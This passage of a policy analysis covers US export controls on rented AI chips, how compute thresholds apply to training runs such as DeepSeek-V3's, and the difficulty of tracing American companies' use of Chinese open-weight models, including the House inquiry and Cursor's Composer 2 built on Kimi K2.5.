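| New York's act | Safety plans and incidents | The public and the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| BIS remote-access rule, 2026 | Checks on who rents computing power abroad | Chip sellers, who must be able to show BIS | In force |

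### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The last measure in the table came from a gap in the export controls. In October 2023 BIS barred the sale of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the text did not specify whether renting out the chips' computing power counted. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips, and data centres there rented capacity to Chinese companies. The Chinese company iFlytek had already used cloud providers and third parties to access Nvidia's A100 chips, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*.

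The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency considers public comments. According to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule aims to stop companies from getting around the chip controls through data centres in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

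Someone who wants to sell advanced chips, or servers containing them, has to work through these questions:

1. Will the chips go to a data centre outside the United States?
2. Does that data centre provide computing power to covered companies, or will it?
3. Does the computing power available to those companies add up to more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" (TPP)?
4. Does the seller know this, or have good reason to think it highly probable?

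If the answer to all four is yes, the seller needs a licence, and BIS decides each application individually.

The limit is measured in TPP, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which makes 15,832 TPP. The National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s exceed the limit, as do 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The limit is less than half of what the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which never took full effect, would have let a customer buy each year without a licence.

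The rule covers a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore counts as Chinese. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule can also cover intermediaries, such as a customer from an unrestricted country that rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company.

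A seller must obtain information about how the data centre screens its customers, including whether anyone in a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead.

According to National Law Review (2026), a data centre that starts renting covered companies more computing power than the limit allows needs permission from BIS, even if its chips arrived years earlier. Data centres already over the limit had 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, if the seller files a report.

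BIS also now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whether or not anyone there rents them to Chinese companies. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if their suppliers send BIS a monthly report listing the parties, destination, product, quantity and combined total processing performance (TPP).

Those monthly reports may improve the government's view of training more than the customer checks do. They regularly update BIS on where some of the chips are, although nobody has to tell it what a tenant is training. Sellers and data centres keep most of the information from the customer checks, and BIS learns of it when a company applies for a licence or an investigator asks.

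### One training run under the two thresholds

DeepSeek-V3 shows how differently the two thresholds work. Suppose that a Chinese developer rents 757 H100s abroad, one fewer than the number that would exceed BIS's limit. Chips never run at full speed for a whole training run, because they wait for data and for each other. If they average 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak, the 757 chips perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second:

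- A run of 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations takes about 1.1 × 10⁷ seconds, or a little over four months.
- A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or more than ten years.

The four-month figure is roughly right. DeepSeek said that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. That would take 757 chips about five months. But DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier experiments, and a developer needs a lot of computing power to find out which methods work before the final run. A company with only these chips would take much longer to produce such a model.

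| | A run the size of DeepSeek-V3's | A run of just over 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Time on 757 H100s | About 4 months | Over 10 years |
| H100s needed to finish in four months | About 800 | About 24,000 |
| Biden's duty to report a model | Misses it | Catches it if the developer is subject to US law |
| BIS's limit on rented chips | Misses it if the developer accepts a slightly slower run | Catches it in practice, if the chips are abroad and the sellers do their checks |

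The federal threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have covered the largest American training runs but no model like V3. Measured by computing speed, the BIS limit is about 130 times lower than the cluster size that Biden's order required companies to report. It covers a Chinese developer that rents a few thousand chips in one place, whatever it trains on them.

The BIS rule also doesn't cover computing power rented in the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported, as the National Law Review explains. A Chinese company could therefore rent ten thousand chips in Virginia without breaking the rule. The 2024 cloud proposal was meant to address such customers. Without it, a US court could still issue an order to the American operator, but only if someone knew to request one.

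A developer might also try to stay below the limit by dividing a rental among several sites. To account for this, BIS adds together the capacity of "linked data centers", sites that share work over a network as if they were one. But a developer could run unrelated experiments on 700 chips in each of five unconnected data centres and apparently stay below the limit at every site.

Under BIS's reading of its 2023 rule, the seller also needs a licence if a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, which covers a small data centre that serves a single Chinese customer. To avoid this test as well, the developer in the example would need to rent its 757 chips in a data centre with at least twice their computing power.

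### The dispute over BIS's authority

BIS told companies in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that a cloud company's chips stay where they are and the customer receives only the results of a calculation.

BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that the House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that the act would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The bill had not become law when BIS issued its rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says it is unclear whether BIS has statutory authority for the whole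 rule, and notes that the agency's support for the bill implied that it thought it needed new powers.

BIS can answer that it is regulating chips, not a service. American export law has long attached conditions to how a foreign buyer uses controlled goods, and a rule that forbids selling chips to a data centre with certain customers closely resembles those conditions. This defence works well for new sales but is weaker when a data centre that already owns its chips takes on a new tenant. BIS treats that change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", even though the chips have neither moved nor changed owner. WilmerHale also notes that the rule does not say which prohibition an existing data centre would break if it failed to get a licence within the 90 days.

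BIS also claimed that the 2023 phrase "for an entity" had always covered data centres whose main remote user was Chinese, and said that companies that thought otherwise should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable". They are hard to reconcile with the earlier advice, and a company that had followed that advice could reasonably complain that BIS changed the rule after the fact. But a chip bought for a data centre that a Chinese company will occupy almost entirely is "for" that company in an ordinary sense of the word.

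BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of a split within the government. The dispute affects the government's ability to see who trains frontier models, as well as its ability to enforce the rule, because data centres that doubt the rule's legality have less reason to share their customer lists.

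### Megaspeed and Moonshot

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, buys Nvidia chips and rents out their computing power. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed serves Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, and is suspected of diverting advanced chips to China in violation of US export controls. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, with some of the chips possibly ending up in China. Megaspeed has said it complies with US export controls, and the suspicion remains unproven.

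The renting and the alleged diversion are separate matters. Until November 2026, a chip seller could treat Megaspeed as a Singaporean customer, and many lawyers thought that renting to Chinese companies from Malaysia was legal. Under the new rule, the seller has to ask who Megaspeed's tenants are, which should reveal the rentals if everyone answers truthfully. The rule would do less to reveal diversion, because a company willing to smuggle chips would presumably also lie about its customers. Detecting diversion requires someone to check that the chips are still in the building.

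In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, of illegally acquiring Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most powerful. *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, reports that it is unclear how many of the chips the government thinks Moonshot has. The story includes no evidence for the accusation and no reply from Moonshot.

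Bloomberg had also reported that Moonshot has an agreement with Alibaba to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips, a substantial part of the capacity behind its Kimi models. If those chips matched the H100 and all worked on one training run at 40 per cent of peak, they could repeat DeepSeek-V3's run in about five days and reach 10²⁶ operations in about five months. These estimates only indicate scale, since the chips may be weaker and Moonshot also needs some of them to serve its users. The agreement is not evidence of wrongdoing, because Alibaba could have bought some of the chips before the controls took effect, or bought versions that the controls allowed.

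The accusation came in the same month as Kimi K3's release. Washington did not stop Moonshot from publishing a model near the frontier, whatever it knew beforehand about the company's chips. If officials learn only after a release that the developer had obtained banned chips, they can punish the supplier, but the weights are already public.

### Training that a count of chips misses

As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less computation, so a fixed threshold becomes less effective. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance at predicting text had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed his order would have needed about 4.4 × 10²⁴ three years later, not much more than DeepSeek-V3 used. The estimate is uncertain and does not measure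 dangerous skills. Distillation can reduce the computation further. If a regulator lowers the threshold to keep pace, the rule applies to more and more developers, many of them harmless.

In ordinary training, all the chips exchange results after every step, so they need very fast connections and usually sit in one place. Newer methods let each group of chips take many steps alone before sharing what it has learned. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used such a method to train a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, with computers on three continents. The run took an estimated 6 × 10²² operations, about a fiftieth of what DeepSeek-V3 took. It showed that scattered training is possible, but not that it is practical at the frontier, where a single well-connected cluster is still much more convenient. BIS's definition of linked data centres would cover a scattered run in principle,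 but a seller who sees only one of the sites might never find out that it was part of one.

Someone who fine-tunes published weights can skip nearly all the computation needed to train a model from scratch. Training DeepSeek-V3 on another billion tokens takes about 2.2 × 10²⁰ operations, which 64 H100s could do in under three hours at the same 40 per cent utilisation. Every threshold that regulators have proposed for general-purpose models is far higher, and one low enough to cover this run would also cover much of ordinary academic research. This seriously limits premise 4's role in the argument for restriction. With better oversight of training, officials could learn that a capable model is on its way, but not who later adapts it to do harm.

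**Models used only inside a company.** The most capable models may be ones the public has never seen. According to AI Frontiers, every leading model spends months inside its developer's company before release, and some may never be released. A model that speeds up research is worth more to a company if its competitors don't have it. In 2025, for example, OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition but did not plan to release it for months.

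Outsiders can find out about an internal model by accident, as they did after the Hugging Face breach. California's requirement that developers send summaries of internal risk is one of the few legal ways officials might learn of such a model earlier. AI Frontiers recommends that the federal government require disclosure of internal models and that CAISI test models earlier in development.

Undisclosed models also weaken NTIA's plan to watch the leading closed models for warning signs. Officials can use most of the time before a rival publishes a comparable model to prepare, but only if they learn about the closed model promptly. If its developer keeps it private for half a year, the rival could publish soon after the government first hears that the capability exists.

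### What officials can still see

A frontier training run is hard to hide. An H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so the 24,000 chips that could reach 10²⁶ operations in four months would draw roughly 34 megawatts, as much as a small town. A data centre that size needs a grid connection, planning permission and a large cooling system. Epoch AI already estimates the capacity of the biggest AI data centres from satellite images and public permits, and an intelligence agency can presumably do better.

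The same reasoning works poorly near BIS's limit. A cluster of 757 H100s needs only about one megawatt and could fit on part of a floor in an ordinary commercial data centre. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, which is enough power for about 7,000 H100s. Between those two sizes, a rental can break the rule without looking unusual from outside. A developer could use a cluster in this range to train models like DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2, which are among the models behind the present concern.

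Host governments can help fill the gap. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). By comparing the two figures, an inspector might notice chips that were recorded as imported but drew no electricity, which would be a useful sign of diversion.

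There is also reasonable evidence that chip limits slow Chinese developers even when officials can't see every training run. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek later blamed its V3.2 model's narrower general knowledge partly on having done less training than its closed rivals. The demand for rented chips in Southeast Asia suggests the same thing, because companies with enough good chips at home would have less reason to rent abroad. This evidence doesn't show how many months the controls have delayed Chinese developers, and DeepSeek has an interest in explaining why it is behind.

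Governments can slow a developer without knowing what it is doing. A satellite image may show a large data centre, but not who its tenants are or whether they are training a model or running one. Officials need the operator's records to find that out. US officials can get these with a court order in the United States, but in Malaysia they depend on the operator's honesty and the local government's help. If the data centre is in China, they have to rely on intelligence or wait for the developer to publish.

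## Why governments struggle to see who deploys open-weight models

Premise 5, that governments cannot reliably see who runs advanced models, is largely true of open-weight models, because one machine may be enough to run a model and American law generally doesn't require the user to tell anyone. Download sites, cloud companies and users each hold only some of the records. These records reveal much more about companies that cooperate than about people who want to hide what they are doing.

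### From download to product

Suppose an American retailer builds a customer-service assistant on a Chinese open-weight model. An engineer downloads the weights from Hugging Face, whose servers can record the time, her network address and, if she has logged in, her account. She saves the files in the company's storage, where other teams can copy them without going back to Hugging Face.

She may then compress the model by storing each weight less precisely (quantisation). A model with 32 billion parameters shrinks from about 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight to 16 gigabytes at 4 bits, small enough for a good consumer graphics card. Compression also makes the file harder to recognise. Engineers identify files by a hash, a short string computed from the contents, which changes if even one bit of the file changes. Anyone can therefore recognise an exact copy of a published model under any name,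 but not a copy that someone has compressed privately.

The retailer fine-tunes the model on its own conversations, which changes the weights again. The retailer then gives the model a new name, runs it on rented servers and connects it to its website, where customers see only the retailer's brand.

| Step | Record it may leave | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|
| Download from a hub | Time, network address, sometimes an account | The hub; the public sees only a total |
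| Private copying | A storage log, or nothing | Whoever runs the storage |
| Compression | A new file with a new hash | The person who made it |
| Fine-tuning | Training logs, and a bill if the machines are rented | The user, and perhaps a cloud company |
| Renaming | Internal notes, if anyone keeps them | The user |
| Hosting | Server logs, and an account if the machines are rented | The user, and perhaps a cloud company |
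| Inclusion in a product | Contracts and technical documents | The seller, and sometimes its customers |

No government office routinely receives any of these records. Investigators could get most of the retailer's records with a legal order, but they would first need a reason to suspect the retailer. A criminal can take the same steps, up to and including hosting the model, on their own machine and delete the logs.

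### The House investigation

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The chairmen, Garbarino and Moolenaar, compared these models with the Chinese network equipment that Congress spent $5 billion to remove. They argued that the models are harder for an inspector to find than a radio on a mast, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

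The committees first wrote in April to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool. According to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026), the committees asked which Chinese models the companies used, why they chose them, and what contact they had with the developers. In July the committees added DoorDash, the food-delivery company, to the inquiry. All three companies supplied documents and briefed committee staff. The committees also received classified briefings, consulted AI developers and cybersecurity executives, and held closed meetings with federal agencies, industry and academics.

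They reached five findings:

1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of that use is hard to track.
2. Companies choose the models for their cost, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and no American open-weight model competes at the same price and performance.
3. Much of the Chinese developers' apparent progress depends on capabilities they extracted from American models, and American firms help supply their training data.
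4. Open release is a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent.
5. The risks are growing as the models improve, and ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how the models behave.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), a news-agency report, says that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb told the committees that it had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one, so there would be no invoice or contract with Alibaba to reveal this use.

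DoorDash also reported no such payments or agreements, although its engineers had downloaded or tested models made by six or more Chinese companies. It had put 25 families of these models to what it called "non-trivial" use, meaning that running each family had cost it $5,000 or more, according to *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post about the report. The total was therefore at least $125,000, a small sum for a company of DoorDash's size. The count leaves out families that cost less to run. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

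The DoorDash figures suggest that dependence on Chinese models varies greatly from one use to the next. Counting the Chinese models in a company does not show this variation. The committees also accepted that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

Three companies are too few to show how common such use is, and the committees called them "illustrative, not exhaustive". The committees also did not uncover these companies' use of Chinese models themselves. The Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that the chairmen acted on a public remark in October 2025 by Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen. Anysphere's use of a Chinese model was also public before the inquiry. The investigation shows that Congress can get detailed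 answers from a company it already suspects, but the committees found no way to identify other companies that use Chinese models.

Both chairmen are Republicans, and phrases such as "stolen intelligence" are part of a political argument. Their recommendations may also carry less weight from January, because Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). These caveats matter less for the usage figures, which came from the companies.

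The chairmen also wrote that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity, because an American developer had found Z.ai's newest model comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete cyber exploits. That finding covers only one skill and comes from a competitor. Epoch AI's broader cyber index put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October, so the chairmen may be right about exploits but wrong about cybersecurity as a whole.

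### How an outsider found Kimi K2.5 inside Composer 2

Anysphere launched Composer 2, a programming model, in March 2026. It presented the model as its own and did not mention Moonshot AI in the announcement. Soon afterwards a developer who posts on X as Fynn noticed that the model's internal name in Anysphere's Cursor software included the string "kimi-k2p5-rl". The first part points to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, with a "p" in place of the decimal point. "rl" is the usual abbreviation for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its own attempts.

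Fynn published the name and remarked that Cursor could at least have changed it. Lee Robinson, who ran developer education at Cursor, then confirmed that Composer 2 had started from an open-source base. He said the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power spent on the final model, and Cursor's own training for the rest. Aman Sanger, a Cursor co-founder, said it was a mistake not to have mentioned Kimi in the announcement. Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said Cursor had used Kimi through Fireworks AI, an American hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership.

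According to Moonshot, then, there was no unlicensed copying. But customers could not tell that the product they were using was built on a Chinese model. A federal contractor forbidden to use Chinese models could have unknowingly broken the rule by using Composer 2. If Anysphere had given the model a neutral internal name, Fynn would have needed much stronger evidence to persuade anyone.

Mint reported that Anysphere has since told the committees it will explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". SpaceX, which develops its own Grok models, completed its purchase of Anysphere in August, so Anysphere now has an in-house alternative that most companies lack.

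### What the available measures count

**Downloads.** According to Bot Mutiny, the committees found that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the previous year's downloads from the leading site for open models. This is good evidence of interest, but download counts don't show how many people use a model. An automated system may download the same model every time it starts a new server, while a large company may download it once and copy it to a thousand machines. The 3 million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b that Casper and colleagues counted cannot represent 3 million new users a month, because few people have hardware that can run it. A public total also doesn't show which country the downloads came from, whether anyone used the files, or how many people got them elsewhere.

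OpenRouter is an American service that passes customers' requests to many models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60 per cent of the tokens Americans sent through it in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. In October the three most popular models on the service were all Chinese, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

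These figures measure actual use, so they are more informative than downloads. But OpenRouter's users tend to be developers who want to compare models and prices, and a company that uses only Claude or ChatGPT has little need for it. The Chinese share of all American AI use could therefore be well below what OpenRouter's figures suggest. Total use of Chinese models must still be higher than OpenRouter records, because its figures leave out models that companies run themselves. The committees warned that figures from such services could "drastically understate" how common Chinese models are. They are right about the total, but the Chinese share may not be understated.

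Spending is an even poorer guide to how much a model is used. The committees found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when customers buy access through a hosted service. If a company sent 60 per cent of its tokens to a Chinese model at $0.10 per million and 40 per cent to an American one at $3, the Chinese model would account for less than 5 per cent of the bill. If the company ran the Chinese model itself, it would pay the developer nothing, and the cost would appear only as electricity, hardware or general cloud computing.

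Researchers can also scan the internet for machines that respond as model servers. Ollama, a popular free program for running open-weight models, by default accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Some operators change that setting and leave the model open to anyone who finds the address. In January 2026, the internet-scanning company Censys and SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, reported finding about 175,000 exposed Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. Nearly half were set up to let the model use tools, which can include running code or contacting other systems.

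A scan can detect use that neither the hub nor the developer knows about, and hosts often list their installed models. The scan usually reveals a network address and a rough location, but not the owner's name or purpose. Home network addresses change, so the same machine may be counted more than once over 293 days. Even so, the scan probably undercounted overall, because it missed every Ollama user who kept the default setting or used a firewall, and everyone who used a different program.

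Exposed servers also make it harder to identify who is responsible for misuse. An attacker can send requests to a stranger's exposed server, and any log would be on the stranger's machine. Someone who wants to hide can easily keep their own server out of a scan.

Chinese government documents provided some evidence of planned military use that none of these four measures would have detected. According to IANS, the committees found a July tender for a Chinese military cyber-training facility that required the integration of DeepSeek. Another military project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. No hosting company or scanner could observe that network. The committees learned of the plan because the military advertised for suppliers, which a criminal group has no reason to do.

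### Bills of materials

Several of the committees' 12 recommendations were meant to help buyers and officials find out which models are in use. The committees proposed a standard for model provenance (a model's origin and later changes) and an "AI bill of materials". Software companies already use bills of materials to list a program's components, so that a buyer who hears of a flaw in one component can check whether the program contains that component. An AI bill of materials would need to list at least the base model's name, version and developer, the hashes of its files, and any fine-tuning.

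DoorDash could produce most of this fairly easily, since it knows which model families it has deployed. It also told the committees that it checks model files against their hashes. This confirms that a file is the one the developer published, but not that the model is safe. If Anysphere had supplied such a bill with Composer 2, customers would have known about Kimi K2.5 from the start.

One careless contributor can make the list unreliable. If a retailer buys an assistant from a supplier that bought its model from someone else, each company relies on what the previous one disclosed. Employees can also run a model on a work laptop without anyone adding it to an inventory. The measure would still be useful for government purchases, because a buyer can refuse any product that comes without a list and sue a seller who falsifies one.

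A ransomware gang, by contrast, has no customers to inform about its model. The bill of materials could help victims only indirectly, by showing them which of their own products contain a model with a known weakness.

### Mandatory disclosure of Chinese models

In November 2026, The Straits Times carried a Reuters report that the Trump administration was considering whether to make American companies disclose on their websites any use of Chinese models. Three people told Reuters that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed the idea. The aim was to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule.

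A notice would have added little to what Airbnb's chief executive had already said in public. It would have mattered more for Anysphere, but the rule would need to define a Chinese model. Anysphere's Composer 2 had a Chinese base, but on Robinson's figures about three-quarters of its training computation came from an American company. A rule covering every descendant of a Chinese model may require a company to disclose a model whose ancestry it doesn't know, while exempting heavily retrained models could let a company avoid disclosure by training a little more. DoorDash's case also raises the question of a minimum size, since DoorDash chose its own threshold of $5,000 per model family and another company might choose differently.

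Officials would also need a way to catch companies that did not disclose their models. They might hear from employees, find an internal name carelessly left exposed, as Fynn did, or test the product. The duty might lead a company to drop a Chinese model that worked well and posed little risk, and supporters see that as part of the purpose.

The proposal responds to American dependence on China and does almost nothing about malicious users, who will not post a notice. It also covers only Chinese models, so it would not apply to someone who removed the safeguards from gpt-oss and used it for fraud.

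### Testing where a model came from

Technical tests could partly replace trust in a seller's word. A model's weights begin as random numbers, so two models trained from separate starting points end up with unrelated weights even if they behave alike. Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so the new model's weights remain measurably similar to its parent's. A tester can compare two models' weights and calculate how likely their similarity would be if the models had been trained independently. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) applied such tests to all 210 pairings of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair.

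Comparing two models' weights to see whether one descends from the other requires both sets of weights, and a company selling a closed product keeps its weights private. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) therefore compares only the models' outputs. The test gives two models the same prompts and checks whether they agree on the next word more often than unrelated models do. Across more than 600 models, 90 to 95 per cent of those it flagged as descendants were correctly identified, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of all the descendants.

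Those results are encouraging, but the largest models tested had 4 billion parameters, against about a trillion for Kimi K2.5. Heavy retraining of the kind Cursor described might also hide the relationship. A larger share of alarms would be false if true descendants were rarer among commercial products than among the models in the study. Evidence from outputs alone would justify asking the company for its records, but not imposing a penalty.

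Distillation makes weight comparisons harder to interpret. If a developer trains a new model from scratch on Kimi's answers, its weights will not derive from Kimi's, and a comparison should correctly find no relationship. But the model may still have acquired some of Kimi's behaviours and flaws. A provenance rule would therefore have to specify whether it covers weights, training data or both.

A cooperative company can use these tests to check a supplier's claims. The tests may also help police who have seized a suspect's computer, because they can show which published model he altered. They cannot lead police to the suspect, because a tester needs either the weights or a way to send prompts to the model.

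### What hosted services know about their users

Many people use open-weight models through a company that hosts them, and that company can see much more about its users than a download site can. It typically has each customer's account details, payment method and network addresses, and it can keep the prompts and answers, although some hosts promise business customers that they will not. Hugging Face could have checked such records for the requests that LameHug sent. A company that only rents out machines, as Airbnb's provider may do, knows who pays the bill but may not look at which model the customer has installed.

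A host's customer records don't reliably establish nationality. A network address shows where a connection appears to come from, but a user can route it through another country. A payment card shows where a bank issued it. A service that relied on location would misjudge the nationality of a Chinese citizen in Ohio or an American in Shanghai, and a company registered in Singapore may have a Chinese parent. When a customer goes through a routing service such as OpenRouter, the host may see only that service's account. OpenRouter's figures for American use presumably depend on similar clues.

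Operators of closed models also struggle to identify their users. The House chairmen cited federal investigations which found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from leading American models, even though the American companies held the logs and had strong commercial reasons to keep these competitors out. A smaller host that earns money from every request has less reason to check who is using its service.

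Stricter identity checks, like those in the unfinished cloud proposal of January 2024, would help somewhat, because a false identity costs money and can leave evidence. But tighter checks on hosted models would also give people with the most to hide more reason to host a model privately, which open weights allow.

### The case for leaving private use unrecorded

Someone could object that premise 5 treats an ordinary fact about software as a defect. Governments keep no register of who runs a particular database, operating system or encryption program, although criminals use all of them. Private use is also valuable because, for example, it lets a hospital analyse patient records without sending them to another company. A general duty to report such use would expose sensitive work and mostly burden people who comply.

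Uren also finds the House report's account of the specific risks "a bit handwavy". The committees warned that ordinary evaluations might miss problems in Chinese models, but he points out that this is probably true of any AI system. He was reassured that DoorDash treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, accepts only secure file formats and uses overlapping safeguards. But Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, that companies "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost". DoorDash's account is evidence against such a sweeping claim, though it comes from the company itself and is little guide to smaller firms with no security team.

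Privacy is a strong objection to a register of everyone who runs a model, but a much weaker one to bills of materials. A seller can tell its customers which model is inside a product without recording anyone's prompts. Officials can also demand more from a contractor or a power company than from a private citizen, because a failure at either would harm many other people.

Governments will probably have to keep relying on evidence from attacks to learn about malicious users. The House chairmen described a series of breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports they cited, the attacker used an open-source Chinese tool for testing network security, powered by a DeepSeek model. Those reports named the software after the banks had lost control of their systems, and the model's name does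 not identify the attacker because anyone can download the model.

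## How US policy has treated open and closed models

The strictest US controls have mostly fallen on targets other than open-weight models, although open-weight models would be the main target if the five premises guided policy. Federal officials have often warned about open weights since 2024, but by late November 2026 they had not stopped any developer from publishing them. The government's most drastic action against models took two closed ones offline, and its broadest controls apply to chips. Its only formal restriction on an open-weight developer's models was a decision not to use them in its own civilian offices.

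### From monitoring to promotion

President Biden's 2023 order asked the Commerce Department what to do about published weights. In response, NTIA (2024) considered three policies: restricting weights, monitoring, and accepting or promoting openness. On 30 July 2024 it recommended that the government leave the weights of existing models unrestricted but watch for risks and prepare to act.

According to NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, restricting open weights might make biological weapons harder to obtain and keep rival countries from building on American models. But it would slow outside safety research and could drive talent and investment abroad, and the risks would remain if other countries let their developers publish weights. Promoting open weights would burden developers least, but officials would understand less about the dangers as those dangers grew. Monitoring would cost money and require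 companies to disclose more, but it would give the government time to hire experts and learn.

NTIA chose monitoring because it found too little evidence about marginal risk either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It also worried that a ban would prevent researchers from gathering more evidence by studying open-weight models.

NTIA's *Recommendations* explained how monitoring should work. For each danger, officials would choose an early sign, set a threshold, and plan how they might respond if the sign crossed it. For example, they might track how often the best closed model completes a simulated network attack, and agree that a certain success rate would prompt a decision on whether to let anyone publish the weights of a comparable model.

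NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a closed model gaining a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Restrictions would work best during that time, because nobody can remove the capability from circulation afterwards. The runway lasts three to eight months on most estimates from 2026, which gives an agency little time to write a rule and defend it in court.

NTIA also admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively, though the plan depended on both. NTIA wanted officials to require audits of some advanced closed models where the law allowed, and to set criteria for testing certain models before their developers published the weights. Less than six months later, President Trump revoked the order that required developers to report to the government. CAISI's evaluations supply some of the evidence NTIA wanted,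 but the cyber benchmarks under Trump's own order are classified, so outsiders can't tell what result would lead to a restriction.

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models. FedScoop (2025) reported that its drafters wanted America to have "leading open models founded on American values". They reasoned that such models could become worldwide standards in some areas of business and academic research, and so had "geostrategic value". The plan let developers decide whether to publish their models. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) describes this support as unexpected, because some administration members worried that China was benefiting from knowledge Americans shared.

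NTIA weighed the benefits of openness against its risks, while the Action Plan treated openness as a way to win influence. Under that newer reasoning, restricting open models becomes harder to justify as Chinese models improve, because every American model that stays closed leaves more of the market to them.

### The June order and the letter to Anthropic

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to The Straits Times, the administration had sped up its work on AI safety after Anthropic warned in April that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws. The order invites companies to submit their most advanced models for government review. It allows officials access to certain models for up to 30 days before release, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

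On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, as Khawam explains. American export law has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Anthropic therefore couldn't comply by blocking foreign network addresses, since a customer in California might be a Canadian citizen. It had no way to verify every user's nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

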